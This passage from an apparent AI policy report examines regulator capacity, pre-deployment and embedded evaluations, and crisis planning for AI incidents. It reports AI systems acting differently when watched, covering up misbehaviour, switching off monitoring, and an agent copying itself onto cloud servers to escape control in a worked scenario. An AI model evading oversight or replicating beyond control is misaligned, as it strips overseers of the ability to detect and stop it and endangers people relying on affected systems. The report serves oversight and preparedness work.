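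The fieldwork ended in January 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos and before regulators began asking banks how their older computer systems would withstand such models. Some authorities may have changed their plans since. Collecting basic data would be an inexpensive first step. Regulators could use a yearly form to ask each firm which models it uses, for which decisions, and how it would manage without them.

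### Can a small team do enough?

Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, argues that the AI Office should concentrate its limited staff on the few companies with the most capable models. This is a strong argument because the Office sent safety questions to only about ten companies. Its evaluation unit has between three and four people for each, a ratio few regulators of hospitals or banks could match.

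Whether that is enough depends on how thoroughly they work. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of the 36 staff do evaluations, each working 44 weeks a year, and ten companies each release three important models a year.

| | Evaluations possible with 36 staff | Evaluations possible with 160 staff | Models released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check: 4 people for 6 weeks | 33 | 146 | 30 |
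| Thorough check: 6 people for 12 weeks | 11 | 48 | 30 |

The current team could check every model quickly, or about a third of them thoroughly. A team of 160 could check all of them thoroughly and have time left for incidents. The Office could also rely partly on outside evaluators, but it would then need enough expertise to notice poor work.

A small team that follows the latest incident closely may have nobody left to look at biological risks or manipulation. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology warned the Commission against devoting all its enforcement effort to cybersecurity and loss of control just because they make headlines. Touzet agrees that regulators should not neglect dangers that have not yet produced a visible warning.

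Existing law can cover some of what a small AI team cannot. Equality law applies whether a person or a model rejects a job applicant, and data protection and cybersecurity laws apply to AI companies too. New rules are most useful where older laws leave a gap, such as when a model is dangerous but has not yet harmed anyone. But laws also need regulators who can enforce them, and the British evidence suggests that regulators can have little capacity to look for violations even where legal coverage is broad.

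Legislators also have a reason to wait, because rules they write early can miss problems that appear later. The code of practice addressed stolen models and serious harm, but apparently not agents quietly passing notes on somebody else's website, as in the German wiki case. This is a stronger argument against detailed technical rules than against collecting information, since regulators need reports of unexpected behaviour to write better rules later.

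### Measuring what a regulator can do

Headcount is a weak measure of a regulator's capacity. A total of 36 does not show how many staff are engineers who can test a model and how many are lawyers who can defend a fine, and the Office needs both. It also does not reflect gaps in leadership, such as the evaluation unit's lack of a permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025, while it was preparing for its new powers. Even four times as many staff would not have removed the American export controls on Mythos.

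A better measure would be how quickly and accurately a regulator performs its main tasks. Some of the evidence needed to judge the AI Office this way is already public.

| Measure | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Time from gaining its powers to the first formal request | 22 days |
| Share of known incidents that companies formally reported | Mixed: OpenAI reported the wiki but not RubyGems |
| Time from an incident to the company's report | Unknown for the wiki, because the Commission withheld the date |
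| Time from seeking access to a model to testing it | Months for Mythos |
| Time from finding a problem to a correction that works | No public figure |
| Share of serious faults that its evaluators find | No public figure |

The first result is good, but sending a letter is the easiest task on the list. The Commission could fill in the third row immediately by publishing the dates of incident reports, which would reveal few commercial secrets. It could publish the information for the fourth and fifth rows every year for each company, leaving out technical details.

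The last row is the most important, because a regulator judged only on speed would be rewarded for superficial work. The Office could measure it much as airports test their screeners. A research group would prepare several models, some with a known hidden fault, such as a tendency to switch off monitoring during long tasks. The evaluators would examine them under their usual time limits without knowing which were faulty. The results would give the Office its own catch rate and false-alarm rate, and show whether it most needs more people, more time or better access.

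## Testing by governments and outside evaluators

The EU's AI Office can order a company to let it evaluate a model. Nearly everyone else who tests frontier models does so with the developer's agreement. Pre-deployment testing, which checks a model's abilities and behaviour before its release, therefore depends on negotiations over what testers may use, how long they have, and what they may publish.

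### How a test works

A tester with the same access as a customer will soon run into safeguards that make the model refuse dangerous requests. A refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task, which matters because someone may later get around the safeguards. The US government's testing centre, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), announced in May 2026 that developers frequently give it models with reduced or removed safeguards. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

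Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write that outside evaluators often have limited access to the model, limited information and little time, which can make their results less rigorous. The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access but does not define the term.

Evaluators can reach the wrong conclusion if they have too little time. In July 2025, the American centre looked for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the team found two flaws but at first thought the product's other protections would stop attackers from exploiting them. After more analysis, the team combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time.

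Testers also have to write questions that were not in the model's training data, since a model trained on a test will score better than it should. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a recent example, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with the federal centre. The answers could be used for good or bad purposes. Experts selected the questions, reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them, and Scale keeps them private.

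Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the questions. The models were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached about 67%. Scale also compared the models' ratings of each question's risk with experts' ratings, and the two often differed. The models usually answered even when they identified that a question could serve a harmful purpose.

The second result shows a weakness in the safeguards, but the first is harder to interpret. An accuracy of 67% is alarming if a beginner with a search engine would get 20%, but much less so if the beginner would get 60%. Scale's researchers wanted to know how much a model would help a beginner. The most direct way to find out is to give beginners the same task with and without the model, but that takes far longer than marking 600 answers.

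### What a pass means

When a model passes a test, testers have failed to find a particular problem in a particular version, with the access and time they had. How reassuring that is depends partly on how many times they tried, because an attacker can make thousands of attempts. If a model succeeds at a hacking task in 10% of attempts, a single attempt will probably fail, but 30 attempts have about a 96% chance of at least one success.

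Rare misbehaviour is also easy to miss. If an agent does nothing harmful in 1,000 test runs, its true rate of harmful behaviour could still be as high as 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a company whose agents carry out a million tasks a day would have 3,000 harmful runs a day. Even this calculation assumes that the agent behaves the same way in tests as in use. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI showed that models behave differently when they are aware of being evaluated.

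A correct final result can also hide a mistake, as it did when an agent measured one fruit fly instead of the whole group. In Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, Sayash Kapoor, one of the researchers who argue for building institutions while deployment goes on, said an agent can book the right flight and still make a huge mistake on the way, such as sending the traveller's passport details to the wrong website. He said there was still no standard process for testing how safely agents act, even on simple tasks like booking a flight.

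Testers who check every step an AI system takes need a reliable record. In October 2026, METR warned that AI systems could cover up their misbehaviour. It recommended giving the tools that record the systems' actions as much protection as critical security systems.

METR argued in January 2025 that AI models can be dangerous before public deployment. The Hugging Face break-in, carried out mostly by an unreleased model, supports this. Testing therefore has to begin before a company lets a new model run with tools and internet access, even internally.

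### Thirty days in Washington

The main American scheme is voluntary and covers only hacking ability. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. It gave agencies 60 days to set up the following process:

1. Agencies develop classified benchmarks for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models.
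2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. Developers who take part give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners".
4. The government and the developer together choose those partners, who use their early access to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

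The 30 days come before the release to partners, so the public may get the model even later. The order states that nothing in this part authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models. Officials who found a serious danger could warn the company, but this process doesn't give them the power to stop the release.

The administration finalised the voluntary framework in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News. Outsiders therefore couldn't check which tests companies had agreed to or what happens when a model does badly. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had warned in July that dangerous models could escape review if major developers declined to take part, officials defined covered models too narrowly, or the review was too short.

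Whether 30 days is too short depends on what officials want to find out. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and had found several new vulnerabilities. A similar search would fit into the government's window, but a thorough study of how a model behaves during long tasks might not, especially if officials have to learn how to use the model first.

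The government can act much more forcefully outside this scheme. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, and suggests that Congress consider how such actions affect companies' compliance. Showing officials a dangerous model early gives them a reason to act against the company, so a company that expects an order instead of advice may prefer not to volunteer.

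### The federal centre and the September accord

The body that has done much of the government's testing is small and unstable. It began as the AI Safety Institute, became CAISI, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The Associated Press reported in November that it receives $10 million a year, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. One director, hired in April, lost the job within days. The next, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and the director of the centre's parent institute took over temporarily, according to SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*.

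If a specialist costs $250,000 a year, including overheads, $10 million pays for 40 people and leaves nothing for computing. The centre may still be testing models without publishing reports. But members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, so even legislators had trouble learning what the centre was doing.

The White House has since taken more control. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move there. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff were to report informally to a White House office. Some people hope this will bring the centre more influence and money, but critics fear officials will soften findings to please the industry. Publishing the centre's results would help settle the matter, since readers could compare them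 with those of other testers.

Meanwhile, the administration has asked companies to arrange their own checks. Infosecurity Magazine sets out the four layers of control in the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find;
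- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company acts.

This structure is sensible, and the second layer might have noticed that OpenAI's monitoring was off during the July hacking tests. But the company employs the people in the first two layers and chooses the auditor in the third. Trump called the accord morally binding, but the Associated Press found that the administration had not explained how it would monitor compliance. A board that ignored a bad report would be breaking a promise but would not be breaking the law.

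### Britain's larger institute

Britain spends much more than the United States on government testing. Associated Press puts the American centre's budget at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, which implies roughly $80 million a year for Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute's website gave a similar figure in 2025, £66 million a year, and reported more than 100 technical staff. Like the American centre, the institute relies on voluntary agreements with developers.

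One of its early published evaluations shows what this kind of testing produces. In November 2024, the British and American institutes released joint results for an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They compared it with the previous version and with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* gives these results:

| Area | Result |
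|---|---|
| Biology | Below human experts on research questions, but above them in some cases when the model could use bioinformatics tools |
| Hacking | Completed 90% of tasks at non-expert level and 36% at apprentice level |
| AI development | Did better than the comparison models at improving the quality and speed of an AI model |
| Safeguards | Gave answers it should have withheld when testers used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around restrictions |

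Grouping the hacking tasks by difficulty is much more useful than giving a single average, because it shows readers roughly how hard a task the model could complete. The biology results show how much a test's findings depend on its set-up, since testers who had given the model no tools would have concluded that it was always worse than experts.

These results are for a model that is two years old and far behind current ones. The test had no pass mark, and neither institute approved or refused the model. Anthropic had released it four weeks before the results came out. The published report could help other developers and the public understand the model, but the institutes could have influenced its release only through private conversations.

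### Evaluators inside the companies

Since September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to admit embedded assessors, as Amodei proposed. Six METR employees now have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to Anthropic's systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic worries the architecture could leak because evaluators may also work for other companies.

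Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may criticise in public without revealing the missing text. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons part of Anthropic's latest risk report, is in the lowest of three tiers and needs approval to publish.

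OpenAI chose four assessors in November, each with a separate task. The table combines the terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* with those quoted and described in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Some categories of information are off limits; narrow redactions |
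| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert controls, and whether anyone could detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI may request redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run; a broader test of monitoring is not yet settled |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about internal-only models |
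| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. It cannot ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because the finding is unfavourable, but it can ask Apollo to remove the confidential evidence behind it. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions and which questions it could not assess, so readers are less likely to mistake a gap in the investigation for a clean result.

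Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), several safety researchers said the programme falls well short of this. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that none of the four assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and only two seem able to talk to employees. If someone not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

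OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. A narrow task also has some merit, because six people with four clear questions may learn more in four months than if they were simply allowed to look at everything.

But the restrictions on interviews are a serious weakness. Assessors who could speak only to approved people might have missed the agents' message board, as OpenAI's own leaders did in early July. As thezvi notes, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. The assessments can reveal faults in the models and the monitoring, but probably not why somebody ignored an alert.

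Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors investigate. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the published terms support the criticism.

### Who pays the evaluator

Companies also influence evaluators through money. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, though developers give it free access to models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. It relies on donations, and in August it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, equal to seven years of the federal centre's budget.

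Accenture, a consulting firm, has a more conventional arrangement, in which Anthropic will pay it to evaluate models and test safeguards. Each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic's share alone would average at least $200 million a year. Evaluators need money on that scale to keep up with developers, but a firm that depends on one client has a reason not to upset it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

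Refusing payment solves only part of the problem, because METR still needs an invitation, and a developer that disliked its conclusions could invite someone else next time. A pooled fund would make evaluators more independent if the fund, rather than the developer, chose who did each assessment.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's work on how fast Anthropic's models are improving is the best evidence so far of what evaluators gain from deep access. For about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October 2026, Anthropic gave METR internal data and let it interview staff. This project was separate from the new embedded programme and began earlier, so it is evidence about deep access in general, not about that programme's terms.

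METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to help from AI. In informal polls and interviews, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The much smaller acceleration in benchmark scores suggests that this figure is a poor guide to the company's overall progress.

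Outsiders could not have established a sustained speed-up in AI progress from released models alone. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* argues that those models were also consistent with a single jump followed by the old rate of progress, but that the unreleased models ruled out this explanation. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three people who investigated OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face break-in, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. If the data surprised someone who follows the field that closely, legislators relying on public information would probably have been further off.

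METR also checked Anthropic's public account of how much AI speeds up its research. In August, the company's risk report described AI as making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). METR compared the public report with a private version and other unpublished data, and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration", as Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports.

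The sentence about research speed could still be true. METR compared this year's progress with earlier years' to get its figure of 1.9, whereas Anthropic was comparing the speed of its research with what it would be without AI. If AI accounted for 60% of the increase METR found, it would have raised the rate of progress to about 1.5 times its earlier level, which is still short of double. A company can publish statements that are each defensible but leave readers with too mild an impression, and an outsider needs the private data to notice.

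METR showed some independence in this review by publishing its criticism only weeks before Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public. It had already reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, and after that review it expected Anthropic to revise the public version (METR, 2026). Outside review can therefore change what a company tells the public.

However, Anthropic redacted some of the findings that had most influenced METR's view of the risk. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, conceded in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worry METR. This is a reasonable defence of some redactions, but readers have to trust METR's judgement without seeing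 some of its most important evidence. A second evaluator with access to the full text could check METR's reasoning without making the details public.

### Resident inspectors and bank examiners

Anthropic compares embedded assessors to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. American nuclear plants also have resident inspectors. Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors both work for a government and have legal powers that METR lacks.

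| | Nuclear resident inspectors | Bank examiners | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | Traditionally at least two at each plant | Dozens at the largest banks | Six |
| Basis for access | Federal rules guarantee access equivalent to that of regular plant employees | Federal law lets examiners of national banks inspect all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath | Agreement with the company |
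| Power to stop something | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can order a shutdown | Regulators can order a bank to end unsafe practices and can remove executives | None |
| Who pays | Mostly the industry, through compulsory fees | Mostly banks, through compulsory fees for national bank supervision | Donors |
| Publication | Most inspection reports are public | Examination reports are confidential | METR publishes, with redactions |

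Industry funding of inspections does less harm when the law sets the fee and the regulator picks the inspector. A bank, for example, can't reduce its fee by asking for a more lenient examiner. The same arrangement could work for AI companies, and it would provide the pooled funding that Anthropic says it favours.

The six METR employees outnumber the resident inspectors at many nuclear plants, but those inspectors oversee reactors whose designs change slowly, and specialists elsewhere in the commission support them. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects them to spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents.

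More assessors would help only if they looked in the right places. In 2012, JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on trades by its chief investment office. The New York Times reported that roughly 110 federal examiners were working inside the bank at the time, but none in that unit's offices. If an AI company chooses which training run or which employees its assessors can see, it could unintentionally steer them away from a problem. Assessors need to be able to follow a lead into another part of the company, as METR may be able to do at Anthropic.

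Bank examiners see so much partly because they keep most of it secret. An AI regulator with the same powers might tell the public less than METR does now, even if it prevented more harm.

### Secret tests and voluntary access

Executive Order 14409 also relies on secrecy. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises it for letting the NSA's director both set the standard for a covered model and decide which models meet it. If the standard were too high, a dangerous model would never enter the review, and nobody outside the government could spot the mistake.

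The Federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as outside assessors, while government agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on developers' money. The Federation also wants published criteria for choosing trusted partners. The proposal would reduce the influence of AI companies, but it is a weaker check on the NSA, because the NSA is part of the Defense Department, which funds many of these centres. An assessor that also reported to Congress would be more independent.

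Evaluators have good reasons to keep their tests secret. A developer could train a model to do well on published questions, and hackers could learn from detailed results which model to use. Outside assessors are also another target for thieves. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and, in a separate incident, probed its systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

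Without helping an attacker, the government could keep its test questions secret and still publish how many models it tested, how long each test took and how many crossed the threshold. Exam boards similarly keep questions confidential until the exam but publish pass rates.

Voluntary access also has practical advantages. Developers have handed over unreleased models and versions without safeguards, and OpenAI worked with the federal centre to find flaws in its own product. Companies might be less open with an agency that could use any finding to block a release. A licensing system would also need far more staff than $10 million a year can pay for. Without enough staff, it would either delay every new model or approve most after a superficial review.

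Voluntary access is weak because a company can refuse it when it has the most to hide. Courts can force disclosure, but usually only after something has gone wrong. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

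Congress could require AI developers to give government testers access to their most capable models, including those in internal use, without requiring a licence. Developers could release a model without waiting for approval unless the testers found a specified danger. Bank supervision works similarly, in that examiners have a right to look at everything but do not approve each loan. The government would still need enough capable testers to use that right, and the power to act quickly on what they found.

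## Crisis exercises and emergency planning

Discovering a dangerous model, or an agent that has escaped onto someone else's servers, helps only if someone can act within hours. Governments prepare by writing emergency plans and rehearsing them in crisis exercises, in which officials or firms respond to an invented emergency. Most AI exercises so far have been tabletop exercises, where participants hear how the crisis unfolds and discuss what they would do.

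### Two ways to plan

Officials can plan by scenario, deciding which emergencies are most likely or most harmful and preparing for each one. Pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020. But *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) points out that the preparations did not allow for people spreading a disease without symptoms, as happened with COVID-19.

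Capability-based planning starts with what a government must be able to do in many different emergencies, such as tracing an attack or disconnecting a network. Planners still use scenarios to find which abilities many emergencies require, so they don't have to guess which emergency will happen.

Britain's National Security Risk Assessment ranks threats by likelihood and impact. According to Mengesha and colleagues, it leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and those it judges less likely than once in 100,000 years. Their sources for these limits date from 2018 and 2021, so the current rules may differ. The two-year limit matters less now that agents have escaped from tests. A bigger obstacle may be that Britain's risk register treats AI as a chronic, or slow-building, risk, when an agent's escape is sudden.

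The British government has also published five scenarios for AI in 2030, which Aldane (2026) describes in *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*. They cover what the world might look like, but not what officials would have to do in it. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, warned in 2025 that governments were underprepared for a major AI incident. Mengesha and colleagues consider the centre's work on incidents detailed but limited to one class of threat.

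### Rating what a government can do

Their own method is meant to cover more ground:

1. Choose the classes of threat. They used loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks.
2. Pick three yes-or-no features for each class. For cyberattacks, these are whether anyone intends the harm, whether only a few actors have the technology, and whether the AI acts without human approval. Three such features give eight combinations, and planners look for a scenario to fit each.
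3. List capabilities as an action and a target. "Contain" and "deployment", for example, means cutting off a model that is already in use.
4. Rate every capability in every scenario.
5. Choose a rule for deciding which capabilities come first.

The raters ask whether the scenario creates a need for the capability, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They then score how much the capability would help and how much harm it would do. Under a "no-regret" rule, a capability gets credit for each scenario in which it helps at least somewhat without doing severe harm.

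Rating all 65 capabilities against 28 scenarios would have meant 1,820 combinations, and the team had time for only 13 of the capabilities, each rated at most twice. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under most rules. But when the team counted only capabilities that could change the course of a crisis, mobilising institutions qualified in just 4% of scenarios, while cutting off a deployed model qualified in 32%. Coordination is a sensible place to start because it is inexpensive and nearly always useful, but a government that can only coordinate may still be unable to stop a crisis.

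The team judged that governments would usually have to prepare 12 of the 13 capabilities in advance. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 at once. If each of those 12 had a 90% chance of working, independently of the others, there would be only about a 28% chance that all of them worked. To raise that to 90%, each would need a more than 99% chance of working.

These ratings are the researchers' own judgements, and nobody tested a real government against them. Mengesha and colleagues say they consider the rankings tentative. Their most practical advice, which doesn't depend on the scores, is to name a lead institution for each type of crisis now and check which AI companies, suppliers and foreign regulators it could reach. Britain already has a suitable process, the National Capabilities Assessment, which covered 23 response capabilities in 2026. But no department is responsible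 for working out which of them an AI crisis would require.

### China's emergency plan

China has included AI security incidents in its general emergency system. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists them alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, as Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. The system has four phases: preparing for emergencies, watching for early signs, responding, and rebuilding afterwards.

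In September 2025, a national standards committee issued guidance that applies these phases to generative AI. It sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommends that companies automatically monitor their models' inputs and outputs. An agreed severity scale could save time in a crisis because officials would not have to invent one.

Zhang and colleagues think the early phases are underdeveloped because China's rules mostly deal with harmful content and ordinary security problems. They want regulators to make developers test for catastrophic risks and commit in advance to what they will do if a model becomes dangerous. Listing AI in a national plan also doesn't mean anyone has rehearsed the response.

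### Officials against rogue agents

RAND, an American research organisation, runs a large programme of AI exercises. Rich Girven of RAND counts 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs of one scenario, beginning in spring 2025. Participants played senior members of the US National Security Council. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and utilities had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. A week later, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading worldwide.

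The players first had to work out whether China had attacked or an AI agent had gone rogue. They wanted to deter China by force if it was responsible, but wanted its help in locking down networks if it was not. They could not do both, so a wrong guess in the first week might have ruined the right response in the second. They found some measures that made sense either way, such as isolating suspect data centres and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

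Players in all four runs also wanted to shut down infected machines, but thought the government had little ability to do so. They didn't know which systems to unplug first or how to coordinate with the companies that ran them, and they saw no existing plan for any of this.

Only 17 of the 50 players were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One run had a single official among 12 players. The results are therefore better evidence of what informed people think is missing than of how a government would behave.

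European officials had similar difficulties with a different crisis. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed model, for large-scale cyberattacks. Participants had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating whether this was one. They also had to rely on the developer's own account of the risk, and acting against the developer meant admitting that the state had backed a dangerous product.

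In the second half, a rival released an equally capable model that had few safeguards and was free to download. This made any government pressure on FlowGPT's maker useless. The scenario is a good test of a plan that depends on one company's cooperation.

In July 2026, members of two US House committees also rehearsed a Taiwan crisis in which suspected Chinese hackers used AI to attack ports, railways and airports, according to SC Media's *Lawmakers simulate AI-backed cyberattack*. They had to choose which networks to defend first. Such exercises prepare people for an enemy who uses AI, which is a more familiar problem than an AI agent that nobody controls.

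### Stress tests for banks

Britain's financial regulators have gone further than most in responding to warnings with scheduled exercises. Parliament's Treasury Committee warned in January 2026 that the financial sector was not ready for a major AI incident, and the regulators agreed in April to take steps, according to the newsletter article *Agents of Change, Indeed*. In June, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said the Bank's frameworks were not built for autonomous agents (Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026)).

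Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) sets out what followed:

- In July, the Bank started a forum where regulators, the Treasury and firms with access to advanced models share information.
- In October, an industry group simulated the disruption of a global cloud provider.
- In December, financial authorities are due to rehearse how they would coordinate during several simultaneous incidents involving frontier AI.
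- In 2027, the Bank's operational stress test will include a frontier AI scenario, and will examine how firms respond and restore their services.

The cloud simulation addresses the risk that many banks lose the same supplier on the same day. The 2027 test should also be more informative than a discussion, as long as firms have to demonstrate the recovery rather than just describe it.

Breeden also suggested "circuit breakers or kill switches" that could halt trading across a market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Halting the market would do harm of its own, but it would be very useful in an emergency because nobody would have to find the faulty agent first.

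### An agent escapes to London

Mengesha and colleagues give the example of an unreleased model that copies itself to rented cloud servers, and argue that imagining it is enough to reveal who would have to detect it, take charge and stop it. The exercise below tries this for Britain, using real laws but invented events and times. An agent escapes during testing at a Californian company and disrupts English hospitals.

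| Hour | What happens and who hears of it | Who can order a stop, and under which law | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | An alert tells the developer's on-call engineer that the agent has copied its model to rented servers in London | The developer can end its own test, but this doesn't stop the copy | A log of the transfer |
| 1 | The developer calls the cloud company | The cloud company can suspend the account under its customer contract. NO POWER: the developer can't force it to | The account's identity, and proof that the copied model is running there |
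| 3 | A hospital's booking system fails, and the hospital calls the National Cyber Security Centre | The hospital can disconnect its own systems. NO POWER: the Centre can advise but not give orders | Records of the attack |
| 6 | Investigators trace the attack to the copy. The cloud company hesitates, because the customer looks genuine | NO QUICK POWER: under the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, a regulator can make a cloud company fix its own security failings, but there may be none | Proof that the cloud company broke its duties |
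| 10 | Police consider asking a court for a warrant to seize the servers | DOUBTFUL: they need grounds to believe that somebody committed an offence, and offences under the Computer Misuse Act 1990 depend on a person's state of mind | Evidence about a person, not just an agent |
| 18 | Three more hospitals fail, and ministers meet | Ministers can make emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 | A threat of serious damage to human welfare, an urgent need, and existing laws that are too slow or too weak |
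| 30 | The developer's 24-hour deadline for warning an authority under California's SB 53 runs out | NO POWER: the law provides for reports and penalties, not shutdown orders | An imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| 36 | Another copy appears on servers in a country that won't help | NO POWER: British ministers can only ask | Whatever that country demands |

No law is needed if the cloud company suspends the AI's account in the first hour, so the most valuable preparation is an agreement between developers and cloud companies on whom to call and what proof is enough to suspend an account. Speed matters because the AI could copy itself. If every copy made another every four hours, one copy would become eight after 12 hours and 64 after 24.

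The first serious gap comes at hour 6, when a company that has done nothing wrong declines to act. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced, would let ministers direct the firms it covers on national security grounds. In October 2026, the government was still considering whether to strengthen it, according to LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns*.

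Until then, ministers would have to rely on the Civil Contingencies Act. Its emergency powers are broad, but the government did not use them even during COVID-19. Regulations made under them lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them. Officials could save hours by drafting a shutdown regulation and having lawyers check it in advance.

Moving the hospitals to the EU would not solve the problem. Lawyers dispute whether the AI Office's power to withdraw a model covers unreleased ones, and even if it does, withdrawing a model doesn't switch off a copy its maker no longer controls.

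The same difficulty affects American proposals to require a kill switch on advanced AI. The idea has support in both parties, but experts doubt that anyone could turn off every system, according to Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), a reprint of an Axios report. A switch at the developer would stop the original test at hour 0. To stop the copies, officials would need powers over the companies whose computers run them. An American court allowed something close to this in 2021, when it let the FBI delete hackers' code from privately owned email servers.

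### What a rehearsal can miss

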